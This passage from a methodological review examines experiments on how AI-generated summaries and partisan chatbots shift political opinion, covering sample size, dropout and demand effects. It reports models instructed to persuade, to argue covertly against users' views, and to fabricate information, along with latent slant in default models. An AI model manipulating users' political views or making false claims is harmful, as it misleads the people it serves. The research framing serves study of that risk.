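A question about the text's own subject will usually pick up more change than a question about politics in general. Shu and colleagues chose something in between. They asked people about strikes in general immediately after they had read about the Seattle strike, rather than asking whether those strikers were right. Yale University's press release *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes the result as more liberal opinions "about the two events". That is a different and less consequential result, because someone can come to admire a strike in 1919 and still want tighter limits on strikes today.

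The search experiment shows how quickly an effect can shrink as the questions move from attitudes to policy. Xu and colleagues asked how people felt about an issue, what they intended to do about it themselves, and whether they supported related policies. The effects in SD, compared with seeing no AI summary, were:

| Summary | Attitude to the issue | Own intentions | Policy support |
|---|---|---|---|
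| Stressed benefits | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Stressed harms | −0.27 | −0.21 | −0.23 |

The benefit summaries had no statistically significant effect on intentions or policy support. Measuring only attitudes would have missed this, and measuring only policy support might have suggested that benefit summaries don't work. Xu and colleagues also compared the harm and benefit summaries directly and found no significant difference on any of the three outcomes, so the results don't show that harm persuades better than benefit. Effects of the same size can easily produce one significant result and one non-significant result.

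How much people already know about the subject also matters. Shu and colleagues picked events that most Americans know little about. Karell told Dolan that they would probably have found no effect if they had used the attacks of September 11, 2001 or the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, because many people already hold firm views on those. In the search experiment, the benefit summaries had a larger effect on the attitudes of people who were less familiar with the issue, but the harm summaries did not. An obscure subject is a reasonable choice for testing whether an effect exists, but not for estimating its size on familiar issues.

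Karell also suggests in the press release that small effects could compound if someone uses chatbots often. They might, but each participant read two summaries once and answered immediately, so the experiment can't show whether a shift of 0.10 lasts until the next day or whether a second shift would add to it.

### Whether to ask beforehand

Shu and colleagues measured opinions on the issues only after the reading. Random assignment makes this a sound design, but it cannot show how any particular person's opinion changed. A shift of 0.10 could occur because many readers moved slightly, because a few moved a lot, or because some moved left and a smaller number moved right.

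Asking the same questions beforehand would also have made the estimate more precise. Most of the variation in political opinion existed before the experiment, and researchers who know each person's starting point can remove much of it from the comparison. If earlier and later answers correlate at *r*, the study needs only 1 − *r*² times as many people for the same precision. With a correlation of 0.8, that is 36%, so a study that needed 800 people per group would need about 290.

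Asking people for their opinion before they read the summary can affect the answer they give afterward. Someone who has just called strikes unjustified may stick to that answer to appear consistent. Repeating the question also makes the purpose of the study easier to guess. Studies of chatbot conversations often use this design despite these risks. Researchers can reduce them by asking the first set of questions some days earlier or mixing them with unrelated ones. They could also limit the first set to something related, such as party or general ideology, which improves precision less but reveals less about the study's purpose.

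### How many people a study needs

The number of participants needed depends mainly on the smallest effect the researchers want to detect. If two groups have *n* people each and opinions are measured in standard deviations, the difference between the groups' averages has a standard error, or typical chance variation, of √(2/*n*).

A difference counts as statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, chance would push the result below the line half of the time. To get a significant result 80% of the time, the conventional target, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total:

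effect = 2.8 × √(2/*n*)

Solving for *n* gives:

people per group = 15.7 ÷ effect²

Shu and colleagues found an effect of 0.14 SD for the default version. Detecting an effect of that size requires about 800 people per group (15.7 ÷ 0.14²). An effect half as large, 0.07 SD, would require four times as many, or about 3,200 per group. If their 1,912 participants were split evenly among four groups, each group had 478.

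| People per group | Smallest effect detected 80% of the time | Chance of detecting 0.14 SD | Chance of detecting 0.28 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.59 SD | 10% | 26% |
| 160 | 0.31 SD | 24% | 71% |
| 478 | 0.18 SD | 58% | 99% |
| 800 | 0.14 SD | 80% | over 99% |

With 478 people per group, the margin of error on an effect is about 0.13 SD. The experiment was therefore large enough to measure the liberal version's effect of 0.28 SD, but rather small for the default version's effect of 0.14 SD, whose true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.27 SD. Only estimates above roughly 0.13 SD are statistically significant in a study of this size, so it could detect a true effect of 0.07 SD only by overestimating it. An estimate just above the threshold, such as 0.14 SD, is more likely to be too high than too low.

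Researchers also have to recruit more people than they need. Karell and colleagues started with 2,410 participants, of whom 402 didn't finish, and then removed those who had spent less than 30 seconds on a text. (The article says 115 people were removed this way, which would leave 1,893, not 1,912.) In total, the study lost about a fifth of its participants. At that rate, a study that needs 800 people per group should recruit about 1,000 per group.

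People who drop out after being assigned a text can also bias the result. If a dull text drives away impatient readers and a lively one doesn't, the remaining groups no longer resemble each other. Karell and colleagues found no sign that people dropped out of some groups more than others, and the quiz results held when they included the fast readers they had excluded.

### Why the default version seemed to affect nobody

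Shu and colleagues also looked at liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately. The liberal version moved all three groups to the left, liberals by 0.21 points, moderates by 0.18 and conservatives by 0.19. The conservative version moved conservatives to the right by 0.17 points and had no significant effect on liberals or moderates. The default version had moved readers overall, but it had no significant effect within any of the three groups.

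The default version could have affected readers as a whole even though the study found no effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, because splitting the sample leaves far fewer people in each comparison. If each ideological group made up a third of the participants, it had about 160 people per version. The table shows that a comparison of that size would detect an effect of 0.14 SD only about a quarter of the time, so missing it in all three groups would be unsurprising.

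Shu and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit no effect with how well they fit a range of possible effects. It gave moderate support to no effect in each ideological group, which is hard to reconcile with the overall result. One possible reason is that such an analysis can favour no effect over a range that includes large effects even when there is a small effect. Another is that the default group had slightly more liberals than the Wikipedia group, which would inflate the overall difference but not the differences within each ideology. Either way, the effect of latent slant, which made the headlines, is the least secure finding in the paper.

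The conservative version's uneven effect also has more than one possible explanation. Liberals may have resisted a text that went against their views, though conservatives didn't resist the liberal one. Shu and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the instruction to be conservative worked against GPT-4o's own lean while the liberal instruction worked with it. In that case, the conservative text may have been less slanted. Scoring the slant of both texts, for example with the measures in JANUS, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

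The default condition used only two texts, one for each event, so adding participants would only make the estimate of those two texts' effect more precise. To learn about GPT-4o's summaries in general, a study needs more events and several summaries of each. Shu and colleagues partly address this in a supplementary analysis, where GPT-4o also tended to give liberal framings to similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, and did so with a simpler instruction too. This suggests that the lean was not peculiar to the two texts, but no participants read the additional ones. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with newer models, whose lean may be weaker, stronger or in the other direction. Researchers could use the same design to test those models, but they can't assume that the estimate of 0.14 SD applies to them.

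### An experiment with 45 people per version

Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) used the same basic design with far fewer people in *When AI Rewrites the News*, presented at the human–computer interaction conference CHI. They had language models write four versions of a news article about American emergency managers who no longer counted on help from FEMA, the federal disaster agency. Each version combined a neutral or extreme (emotionally charged) tone with balanced or one-sided framing. Forty-five people read each version, and another 45 read the original.

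Readers rated the article from 1 to 7 for bias, trustworthiness and how far its arguments favoured one side:

| Version | Bias | Trustworthiness | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.00 | 5.38 | 5.33 |
| Neutral, balanced | 4.80 | 5.27 | 5.27 |
| Neutral, one-sided | 5.02 | 5.20 | 5.42 |
| Extreme, balanced | 5.36 | 5.44 | 5.53 |
| Extreme, one-sided | 5.16 | 5.42 | 5.38 |

The versions made no significant difference to these ratings, but emotions did change. On a 5-point scale, disgust rose from 2.62 for the original to 3.36 for both extreme versions. Anxiety rose from 2.84 to 3.53 for the extreme, one-sided version, while surprise fell from 3.73 to 3.02.

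Khatiwada and colleagues' sample is too small to support their argument that the flat ratings are evidence of how hard it is to shift perceptions by changing a text. They had calculated that 180 people would be enough to detect a medium-sized difference among the four rewritten versions. But a comparison between any two versions, with 45 people in each, could reliably detect only effects of 0.59 SD or more. Pooling the versions to compare the 90 people who read a balanced text with the 90 who read a one-sided one lowers this only to 0.42 SD. If one-sided framing had affected ratings as much as the liberal version affected opinions in the history experiment, a comparison of two versions would have missed it about three times out of four.

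The one-sided texts may not have been very one-sided either. Three political scientists judged that the rewrites worked, but an automated check gave less clear results. It sorted sentences into for, against and neutral, and calculated their entropy, a measure of how evenly they were spread over the three categories, with a maximum of 1.58. The balanced versions scored 1.40 and 1.37, and the one-sided versions 1.30 and 1.22. A text with no opposing sentences can't score above 1, because its sentences fall into only two categories, so by this measure the one-sided versions still contained both sides.

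Some participants also seem to have paid little attention. Khatiwada and colleagues recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They discarded 115 of 225 sets of written answers because they were copied, AI-generated, off topic or otherwise unusable, but kept those participants' ratings. People who rate an article without reading it make the groups look more alike than they are, which could help explain why the average reader found every version, including the original, both fairly biased and fairly trustworthy.

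After the first ratings, participants learned that a language model had altered the article, saw the original, and rated the article again. According to the abstract, this disclosure modestly improved trust, but in the results section trust fell by 0.26 points. The fall is also hard to interpret because seeing the original may have affected the ratings more than learning about the AI did.

Most importantly, the experiment didn't ask readers what they thought about disaster policy. A one-sided article could have changed their minds about whether the federal government should pay for hurricane damage without changing how they rated the article. The results therefore aren't evidence that slanted news doesn't change political opinions.

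## Measuring the effect of talking with a slanted chatbot

In a reading experiment, the researchers choose the text and everyone in a group reads the same one. In a chatbot experiment, they choose only the model and its hidden instructions, so each participant gets a different text, depending on what they ask, which points they dispute and when they change the subject. A hundred such conversations give a much better idea of what a model usually writes under a given instruction than one or two fixed texts do. Shu and colleagues' default version, for example, consisted of just two texts, so its effect might have been specific to those two.

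The drawback is that researchers can't check the chatbot's replies in advance. A chatbot told to lean right may show little slant to someone who only asks for definitions, and it may make a false claim in its fourth reply to someone who argues. Researchers therefore have to check the transcripts for accuracy and slant afterwards, and report the results for each group.

Three early experiments show what can go wrong. In *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai et al., 2024), American voters discussed Joe Biden and Donald Trump with ordinary commercial and open models. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng et al., 2024), Democrats and Republicans discussed obscure issues and a city budget with a model that had hidden partisan instructions. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou et al., 2025), chatbots argued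 for raising or cutting American defence spending.

| | Biden and Trump | Obscure issues and a budget | Defence spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 935 | 299 | 336 |
| Type of slant | Latent | Instructed | Instructed |
| Messages per conversation | 5 | 3 to 20 | At least 6 |
| Comparison group | Wrote down their own views | Neutral chatbot | Neutral chatbot |

### Minimum length and dropout

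Requiring participants to send a minimum number of messages ensures that they all encounter the slant, but it also largely determines how long the conversations are. Most of Wise and colleagues' participants sent exactly the six messages required. Fisher and colleagues asked for at least three, and participants sent five on average, with nobody reaching the limit of 20. Someone using a chatbot at home may ask one question and leave, so these experiments measure the effect of more exposure than many people would get.

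A minimum conversation length distorts the results more when researchers exclude the people who don't reach it. Wise and colleagues recruited 514 people and lost 178 of them, or 35%, to connection errors, conversations that were too short and unfinished surveys. They don't break this number down by chatbot. The breakdown matters because people are more likely to quit talking with a chatbot that annoys them. Suppose 150 people talk with a slanted chatbot. Fifty quit in irritation with their opinions unchanged, and the other 100 move by 0.6 points on average. The study would report a shift of 0.6, although the average for all 150 was 0.4.

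The transcripts contain signs of such irritation. Eight of the 60 conservative men became confrontational, mostly with the neutral chatbot or the one that argued for cuts, and one swore repeatedly at the latter. These men stayed long enough for the researchers to count them, but others like them may have left earlier.

The remedy for dropout is to ask everyone the final opinion question, including people who stop early, and to report how many people each group lost. Potter and colleagues reported that seventeen people quit while talking with a model and two quit during the control group's writing task. The dropout rates did not differ significantly.

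### Chatbots that argued about defence spending

Wise and colleagues asked people to rate their preference for defence spending from 1 (substantially decrease) to 8 (substantially increase). Participants then talked with one of three chatbots and gave a second rating. One argued for a smaller defence budget, one argued for a larger one, and one stayed neutral.

| Chatbot | People | Mean change | Difference from neutral | 95% interval |
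|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 99 | −0.444 | −0.192 | −0.55 to 0.16 |
| Neutral | 123 | −0.252 | | |
| Increase | 116 | 0.181 | 0.433 | 0.09 to 0.78 |

(The group sizes, as published, add up to 338 instead of 336.)

Only the "increase" chatbot differed significantly from the neutral one. Wise and colleagues write in their summary that both slanted chatbots did, but their figures contradict this. They also tested each group's change from its own starting point, and found a significant change for the "decrease" chatbot but not for the "increase" chatbot. The comparison with the neutral group is more trustworthy, because people who talked with the neutral chatbot lowered their ratings by a quarter of a point. A similar drift in the other groups would make the "decrease" chatbot look more effective than it was and hide much of the "increase" chatbot's effect. The comparison doesn't show that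 the "decrease" chatbot had no effect, though, since the interval includes reductions of up to half a point.

It isn't clear why the neutral group drifted. Perhaps the neutral chatbot leaned towards cuts, or perhaps any discussion of the military budget reminds people of schools and hospitals. One conservative who talked with the neutral chatbot changed their rating from 7 to 5 and mentioned education and public health. To tell these explanations apart, the study would have needed a fourth group that gave both ratings without talking to a chatbot about defence.

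The size of the effect is also easy to misread. The changes had an SD of about 1.1 points, so 0.433 points is 0.39 SD. But this is the SD of people's *changes*, while the effects of reading historical summaries were in SDs of people's *opinions*, which usually vary more. If earlier and later answers correlate at *r*, and opinions are equally spread out both times, then:

SD of changes = SD of opinions × √(2 × (1 − *r*))

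With a correlation of 0.8 between opinions before and after the conversation, the standard deviation of changes is 0.63 times the standard deviation of opinions. An effect of 0.39 standard deviations of change is therefore about 0.25 standard deviations of opinion, which is close to the effect of the liberal summaries in Shu and colleagues' experiment.

The chatbots did not significantly change how participants rated any of the five other kinds of spending, not even national security.

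### Why the defence experiment did not isolate framing

The instructions that Wise and colleagues published don't support their claim that their chatbots gave the same accurate facts and differed only in the values they appealed to. If the claim were true, the experiment would measure the effect of framing alone.

One slanted chatbot was instructed to "persuasively convince the user" to decrease the military budget, and the other to increase it. The neutral chatbot was instructed to avoid persuading anyone. Only the slanted chatbots argued for a side, so comparing them with the neutral one doesn't separate the effect of framing from the effect of argument. The instructions also gave both slanted chatbots the same value to use, fiscal conservatism, although the paper describes one frame as pacifist in places.

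The instructions contain no list of facts either. The model generated each reply during the conversation, and Wise and colleagues report no check of the transcripts for accuracy or for shared content. (They also name the model as GPT-4 Turbo in one place and GPT-4o in another.) What participants wrote suggests the content differed a good deal. People who talked with the "decrease" chatbot discussed moving money to schools and healthcare, while those who talked with the "increase" chatbot discussed jobs, technology and trade routes. This difference could be emphasis framing with true facts, but it could equally be new information, some of it false.

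The experiment shows that a chatbot arguing for more defence spending can raise support for it in one conversation. We cannot tell from this result how much of the effect would remain if the chatbot could use only a fixed pool of facts and had no instruction to persuade.

### Whether the chatbots backfired

A persuasive message backfires when it pushes people in the opposite direction. Earlier research mostly looked for backfire after people's factual errors were corrected, and found it rare. Wise and colleagues argue that it is more common when a chatbot's values clash with the user's. They report backfire in 12 of the 35 conservatives who talked with the "decrease" chatbot and 32 of the 62 liberals who talked with the "increase" chatbot.

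Some people will move the "wrong" way in any experiment, because nobody answers questions about their preferences perfectly consistently. The claim holds only if more people move that way with the slanted chatbot than with the neutral one. The table gives the share of each group who raised or lowered their rating.

| Participants | "Decrease" chatbot | Neutral chatbot | "Increase" chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
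| Conservatives | 34% raised, 23% lowered | 26% raised, 17% lowered | 48% raised, 12% lowered |
| Moderates | 17% raised, 44% lowered | 32% raised, 11% lowered | 40% raised, 30% lowered |
| Liberals | 11% raised, 35% lowered | 13% raised, 13% lowered | 37% raised, 11% lowered |

Among conservatives, 12 of 35 raised their rating after talking with the "decrease" chatbot, and 9 of 35 did so after talking with the neutral one. This gap of three people, or 9 percentage points, is too small to tell us much, because chance alone could shift it by about 21 points either way. According to Wise and colleagues, eight of the 12 also took the chatbot's argument as a call to reallocate money responsibly, which sounds more like partial agreement than defiance.

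The evidence of backfire among liberals is weaker still. Only 11% lowered their rating after talking with the "increase" chatbot, compared with 13% after the neutral one. The 32 reported cases of backfire are people whose rating did not change. Wise and colleagues count them because they argued with the chatbot or restated their views more firmly. But 50 of the 68 liberals who talked with the neutral chatbot also kept their rating, and the paper counts none of them as backfire. It reports no backfire in the neutral group as a whole, yet elsewhere it presents a conservative from that group as an example of backfire.

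The idea has some merit because many liberals had already chosen the lowest rating, so the scale couldn't record any further move against defence spending (a floor effect). Reading people's explanations is a reasonable way around this, as long as the coders don't know which chatbot each person used and apply the same rule to all three groups.

Potter and colleagues also describe backfire, in which 15 of 312 Trump supporters moved further towards Trump after talking with models that favoured Biden. In the same experiment, 23 of 317 Biden supporters moved away from Biden, even though the models mostly agreed with them. Some of those 23 said they had learned something good about Trump. Still, more people moved away from the models' view when the models agreed with them than when the models disagreed, so the 15 Trump supporters are poor evidence that disagreement drives people away.

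### When participants guess the purpose

Participants who guess what a study is testing may change their answers to match what they think the researchers expect, which psychologists call a demand effect. Chatbot experiments are especially prone to this, because a chatbot that keeps arguing for one side between the two questionnaires makes the study's purpose easy to guess.

Subtracting the neutral chatbot group's change removes changes that come from answering twice or from thinking about the issue. It leaves in the part of the demand effect that comes from hints about which direction the researchers expect, because only the slanted chatbots give those hints.

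Wise and colleagues tried to limit demand effects by not mentioning persuasion during the task. But after the conversation they asked people "to reassess your opinion on public expenditures", which seems to imply that their opinion should have changed. Fisher and colleagues' consent form told people that the researchers were withholding some details because knowing them could influence the results. This was honest, but it may have led people to guess what those details were.

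People who realise that a chatbot is trying to persuade them may resist. In an experiment with 1,500 participants, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its effect. A demand effect could therefore push an estimate up or down, so researchers can't correct for it by assuming a direction.

Researchers can reduce the risk that participants guess the study's purpose and adjust their answers to fit it. They can have the chatbot discuss several issues, only one of which matters to the study. They can also ask the final question a few days later, in what looks like an unrelated survey, which also shows whether the shift lasts. At the very least, they should ask participants what they thought the study was about before telling them, and check whether those who guessed correctly account for the effect. That check is only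 suggestive, since people who guess correctly may differ from the rest in other ways.

### Partisan chatbots on obscure issues

Fisher and colleagues randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that was already dated at the time of the study. The researchers gave the slanted versions hidden instructions to respond as a "radical left US Democrat" or a "radical right US Republican", take a particular side on the topic, and avoid words such as "liberal" or "conservative" that would reveal their slant.

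Each participant discussed two topics that few people know much about. One was a topic conservatives tend to support, either covenant marriage (a marriage that is harder to dissolve) or a unilateral foreign policy. The other was a topic liberals tend to support, either laws allowing more multifamily housing or the Lacey Act of 1900, which bans trafficking in wildlife and plants. Participants said how much they agreed with a statement about each topic before and after the conversation.

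The table compares each slanted model with the neutral one. Positive numbers mean a shift towards the conservative position, and asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Topic and participants | Liberal model | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative-supported topic, Democrats | −0.85* | 0.98* |
| Conservative-supported topic, Republicans | −0.79* | 0.19 |
| Liberal-supported topic, Democrats | 0.01 | 1.44* |
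| Liberal-supported topic, Republicans | 0.20 | 1.42* |

These are coefficients from an ordinal logistic regression, a method for outcomes that have an order but no fixed distance between steps. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives the number by which the odds are multiplied. For Democrats on the conservative-supported topic, talking with the conservative model multiplied the odds of a more conservative shift by *e*^0.98, or about 2.7. A coefficient of 1.44 means the odds are about 4.2 times as high.

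Democrats moved towards the views of a model biased towards the other side on both topics, and Republicans did so on the conservative-supported one. The topics were obscure, though. Between 53% and 75% of participants, depending on party and topic, had no previous knowledge of the issue, so many were forming an opinion for the first time. The first questionnaire let them answer that they didn't know enough to say, but the second made everyone take a side.

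On the liberal-supported topics, people who talked with the neutral model became more supportive whatever their party, which left the liberal model little room to increase support further. Fisher and colleagues call this a ceiling effect. They suggest that party labels mean little on such issues, since a conservative might like the Lacey Act for its criminal penalties. Alternatively, the neutral model may have described these topics favourably, which would be latent slant. As in the defence experiment, a group that had no conversation would have helped to show how much the neutral model changed people's opinions.

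Comparing the two slanted models with each other avoids the problem, because the neutral model's effect on opinion cancels out. For Democrats, the gap between the conservative and liberal models is 0.98 + 0.85 = 1.83 on the conservative-supported topic and 1.44 − 0.01 = 1.43 on the liberal-supported one. For Republicans, the corresponding gaps are 0.98 and 1.22. On this measure, the model's slant mattered for both parties on both kinds of topic.

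### Advice on a city budget

In a second task, the same participants played a mayor dividing leftover money between public safety, veterans' services, schools and welfare. They proposed a split, got the model's feedback, discussed it and submitted a final split. The slanted models had instructions to favour either safety and veterans or schools and welfare. The biggest changes came when the model and the participant were on opposite sides:

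| Share of the budget | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | −5.7 points | +5.0 points |
| Welfare | −2.7 points | +3.4 points |
| Public safety | +3.0 points | −6.6 points |
| Veterans | +5.5 points | −1.8 points |

These are changes from people's first proposals, without subtracting the neutral group's changes. In each column, only two of the four changes differed significantly from the neutral group's at the 5% level: schools and veterans among Democrats, and schools and public safety among Republicans. Across all combinations of party, model and budget item, 12 of 16 comparisons were significant. That is strong evidence of an effect, but the 12 results are not independent, because the shares have to add up to 100% and anyone who gives more to veterans must give less to something else.

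It's also debatable whether this measures political opinion. The instructions presented the model as a source of feedback for the final decision, and 48% of participants asked for its view. A person who moves five points from schools to veterans may have changed their priorities, or may have taken an adviser's suggestion while playing the role of mayor. Fisher and colleagues did tell participants that the final split should represent their own opinion, which reduces this concern a little.

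### What the transcripts can show about framing

Fisher and colleagues went further than most in studying what their models wrote. They used a version of GPT-4 to label the persuasion techniques in each budget conversation, such as appeals to authority, repetition and loaded language. It also labeled the framing dimensions, meaning the aspects of the issue that the chatbot stressed, such as fairness, economics or security.

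The mix of persuasion techniques did not differ significantly between the three models (*p* = 0.07), but the mix of frames did (*p* ≤ 0.001). The conservative model used the security frame and the health and safety frame more than the neutral model did, and the liberal model differed most in its use of the fairness and economics frames. Fisher and colleagues conclude that the bias appeared in the models' framing rather than in different techniques.

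The frames did differ, but the rest of the conclusion has weaker support. A *p*-value of 0.07 just misses the usual threshold for significance and is not evidence that the techniques were the same. The difference in frames was almost inevitable, because a model that has to argue for more police funding will talk about safety. The analysis also covers only what the models wrote, so it doesn't show whether the frames, the explicit recommendations or something else changed people's budgets.

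The labels also had limited checking. The researchers reviewed 5% of the conversations and found about 95% of the labels reasonable, but they did not look for labels that GPT-4 had missed, at least for the persuasion techniques. They report no check of whether the models' statements were true, and their debriefing warned participants that the models might have produced false information. Just over half of the participants who talked with a slanted model recognised its bias. The experiment is good evidence about models instructed to be slanted, but it can't show what truthful framing would do alone.

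Checking whether people who got more slanted replies moved further can't establish that the slant moved them, because users also shape the conversation. Potter and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, one of the models in their experiment, rate how strongly each model's replies favoured Biden or Trump. Among voters who began undecided, more pro-Biden replies went with larger shifts towards Biden. But the models favoured Biden more when they talked with his supporters, so an undecided voter who was already warming to Biden may have prompted more pro-Biden replies. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the groups comparable but not the individual conversations within them.

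The rating method was also only partly validated. Potter and colleagues showed that Claude's scores for what *participants* wrote correlated at 0.94 with the participants' stated support for Trump. However, it is much easier to spot a Trump supporter explaining their vote than a slight lean in a model's account of healthcare policy. They also checked the ratings of the models' replies by hand, but don't report how often their judgments matched Claude's.

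### Models that nobody asked to persuade

Potter and colleagues ran the largest of the three experiments. Unlike the other two, it tested whether ordinary models sway voters without being told to. In May and June 2024, before Biden withdrew from the presidential race, 695 registered voters each had five exchanges about Biden and Trump with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo. Before and after, they divided 100 points between the two candidates to show which way they leaned.

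The models had no instruction to favour either candidate, but a hidden prompt required every reply to include the model's "own subjective thoughts" on the candidates' policies. The conversations weren't quite natural, because someone who asks a chatbot to summarise two tax plans may get much less opinion.

The best-known result is that Biden's lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. He began with 317 supporters to Trump's 312, with 66 undecided, and ended with 333 to 301, with 61 undecided. The whole change came from 36 people, including 16 undecided voters who moved to Biden and two who moved to Trump. This before-and-after figure doesn't subtract the change in a control group, so it is weaker evidence than a figure that does.

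A control group of 240 people wrote down their thoughts on the candidates' policies without talking to a model. Compared with this group, participants ended up more favourable to Biden on the 100-point scale by 1.7 points after talking with Claude, 1.5 points after talking with Llama, and 2.3 points after talking with GPT-4. All three effects were statistically significant. Potter and colleagues don't give a control-adjusted figure for Biden's lead, so its rise to 4.6 points can't be taken as the causal effect of the models.

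Potter and colleagues added the control group to address doubts about causation, but assignment to it wasn't fully random, because 200 of its original 250 members took part on dates when nobody was talking with the models. The groups were similar in age, party, candidate preference and nearly everything else the researchers measured, but differed in previous use of ChatGPT. These similarities make a large bias less likely, but even a small one could matter when the effects are only about two points.

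Ceiling effects were severe because more than two-thirds of the people who talked with a model started at one end of the scale and could move in only one direction. Of the 317 Biden supporters, 253 had given him all 100 points at the start, and 225 of the 312 Trump supporters had done the same for Trump. Random changes in their answers would pull both groups' averages towards the middle. But Trump supporters' average lean towards Biden rose from 8.1 to 10.6 points, while Biden supporters' average stayed at 93.1. Random changes alone can't easily explain this difference, which suggests a real shift towards Biden.

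The experiment doesn't establish that the models' slant caused the shift, because the control group got no new information and had nobody to talk to, and either difference could have contributed. GPT-4 was the least pro-Biden of the three models and had the largest estimated effect. The estimates are too imprecise to rank the models, but they provide no evidence that the most slanted model moved people most. A stronger test would add a version of the same model whose replies are equally informative but balanced or pro-Trump. Potter and colleagues say that they can't tell which features of the conversations moved voters, and that a different prompt or a different moment in the campaign might have changed the result.

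All three experiments required people to talk about the issue. A later field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), shows that this requirement makes a large difference. Its chatbot covertly argued against people's views on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. This shifted their attitudes by only 0.034 SD in eight weeks, while a single overt conversation about basic income shifted them by 0.36 SD.

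## Separating the effect of framing from that of information and false claims

The larger shift after the open conversation about basic income may not have come entirely from framing. Over several replies, a chatbot that argues for one side will tell people facts they didn't know, give them arguments they hadn't considered, leave out whatever doesn't help its case, and perhaps make mistakes. Any of these could change someone's mind. A neutral chatbot differs from a slanted one in all of these ways at once.

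The right response to a shift in opinion depends on its cause. If people changed their minds because they learned something relevant, there may be nothing to fix.

### What false claims add to persuasion

The largest relevant study is by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, they collected 76,977 responses on 707 political issues and tested 19 models. They instructed each model to argue for a set position using one of eight randomly assigned strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the user's moral values, or presenting facts and evidence.

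Models told to present facts and evidence shifted opinion the most, by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. But models were often less accurate in the settings where they were more persuasive. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to present facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies.

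The table shows how four other changes affected persuasion and the share of accurate claims, both in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Having a second model pick the reply it predicts will persuade most | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training a model on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
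| Telling a model to use fabricated information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

The last row is the most direct test of whether falsehood itself persuades. Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to make things up and compared it with the same model under the ordinary instruction to present facts. The model made more inaccurate claims when told to make things up, but it was not significantly more persuasive (*p* = .157). Across all their experimental conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not significantly predict persuasion once they took the total number of claims into account. They see this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of making many claims and not a cause of persuasion.

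The evidence is fairly weak, though. In a conversation with 20 claims, a rise of 2.5 percentage points is half a claim. The *p*-value implies a 95% interval for the effect from about −1.7 to 0.3 points, so the extra falsehoods probably added little, but a conversation full of them might have a different effect. In the comparison across conditions, inaccurate claims and total claims also tended to rise together, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. The most persuasive conditions averaged 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, while the overall averages were 5.6 claims and 16%.

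The link between persuasion and the number of claims has also not been shown to be causal. Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the strategy, not the number of claims, and a model told to present facts may also write longer replies or sound more like an expert. Across strategies, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, with a wide 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

### Why dense information can still be framing

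Framing may also have contributed to the persuasion in these results, because every model was arguing for one side, which favours choosing facts that help that side. A conversation with 20 true claims in favour of a rent cap and none against it contains a lot of information, but it is also an extreme case of emphasis framing. Counting claims can't show how much of a shift in opinion came from the facts people heard and how much from the facts they didn't hear.

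Telling the model to appeal to moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. Talking about values may leave less room for facts, and the models in this comparison were already arguing for a side, so the result doesn't show that framing an issue around values is ineffective. A test of the frame itself would have to keep the facts the same.

The results make it plausible that a chatbot could shift opinion about as far with true claims alone as with a mix of true and false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't test this directly because they had no condition that excluded false claims. Costello and colleagues came closer by instructing a chatbot to be truthful while it argued for conspiracy theories.

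### Varying the facts and the wording separately

A factorial design can separate the choice of facts from the wording. It varies two or more things independently and randomly assigns people to every combination. Suppose researchers studying the bus measure have a fixed fact pool with six facts in its favour and three against it. They write four texts:

- balanced facts in neutral words
- the same balanced facts in words that favour the measure
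- one-sided facts in neutral words
- the same one-sided facts in words that favour the measure

The balanced texts contain three facts from each side, and the one-sided texts contain the six favourable facts. Every text has six facts in case the number of claims itself persuades people. Texts with the same facts should present them in the same order. The invented results below show average support for the measure on a 100-point scale.

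| | Neutral wording | Slanted wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced facts | 50 | 53 | 3 |
| One-sided facts | 56 | 60 | 4 |
| Difference | 6 | 7 | |

Slanted wording raises support by 3 points when the facts are balanced and by 4 when they are one-sided. The wording effect is the average of the two:

wording effect = ((53 − 50) + (60 − 56)) ÷ 2 = 3.5

The effect of selecting one-sided facts is the average of the differences in the other direction:

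selection effect = ((56 − 50) + (60 − 53)) ÷ 2 = 6.5

The interaction measures whether wording matters more when the facts are one-sided:

interaction = (60 − 56) − (53 − 50) = 1

A study that compared only the balanced, neutral text with the one-sided, slanted text would have found a difference of 10 points, but it couldn't have shown that about two-thirds of this difference came from the choice of facts.

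The wording and selection effects are relatively cheap to estimate because each uses the answers of everyone in the study. The interaction is much more expensive. If support has an SD of 25 points, these are the numbers needed to detect each effect 80% of the time:

| Effect | Size in points | Size in SD | People per text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
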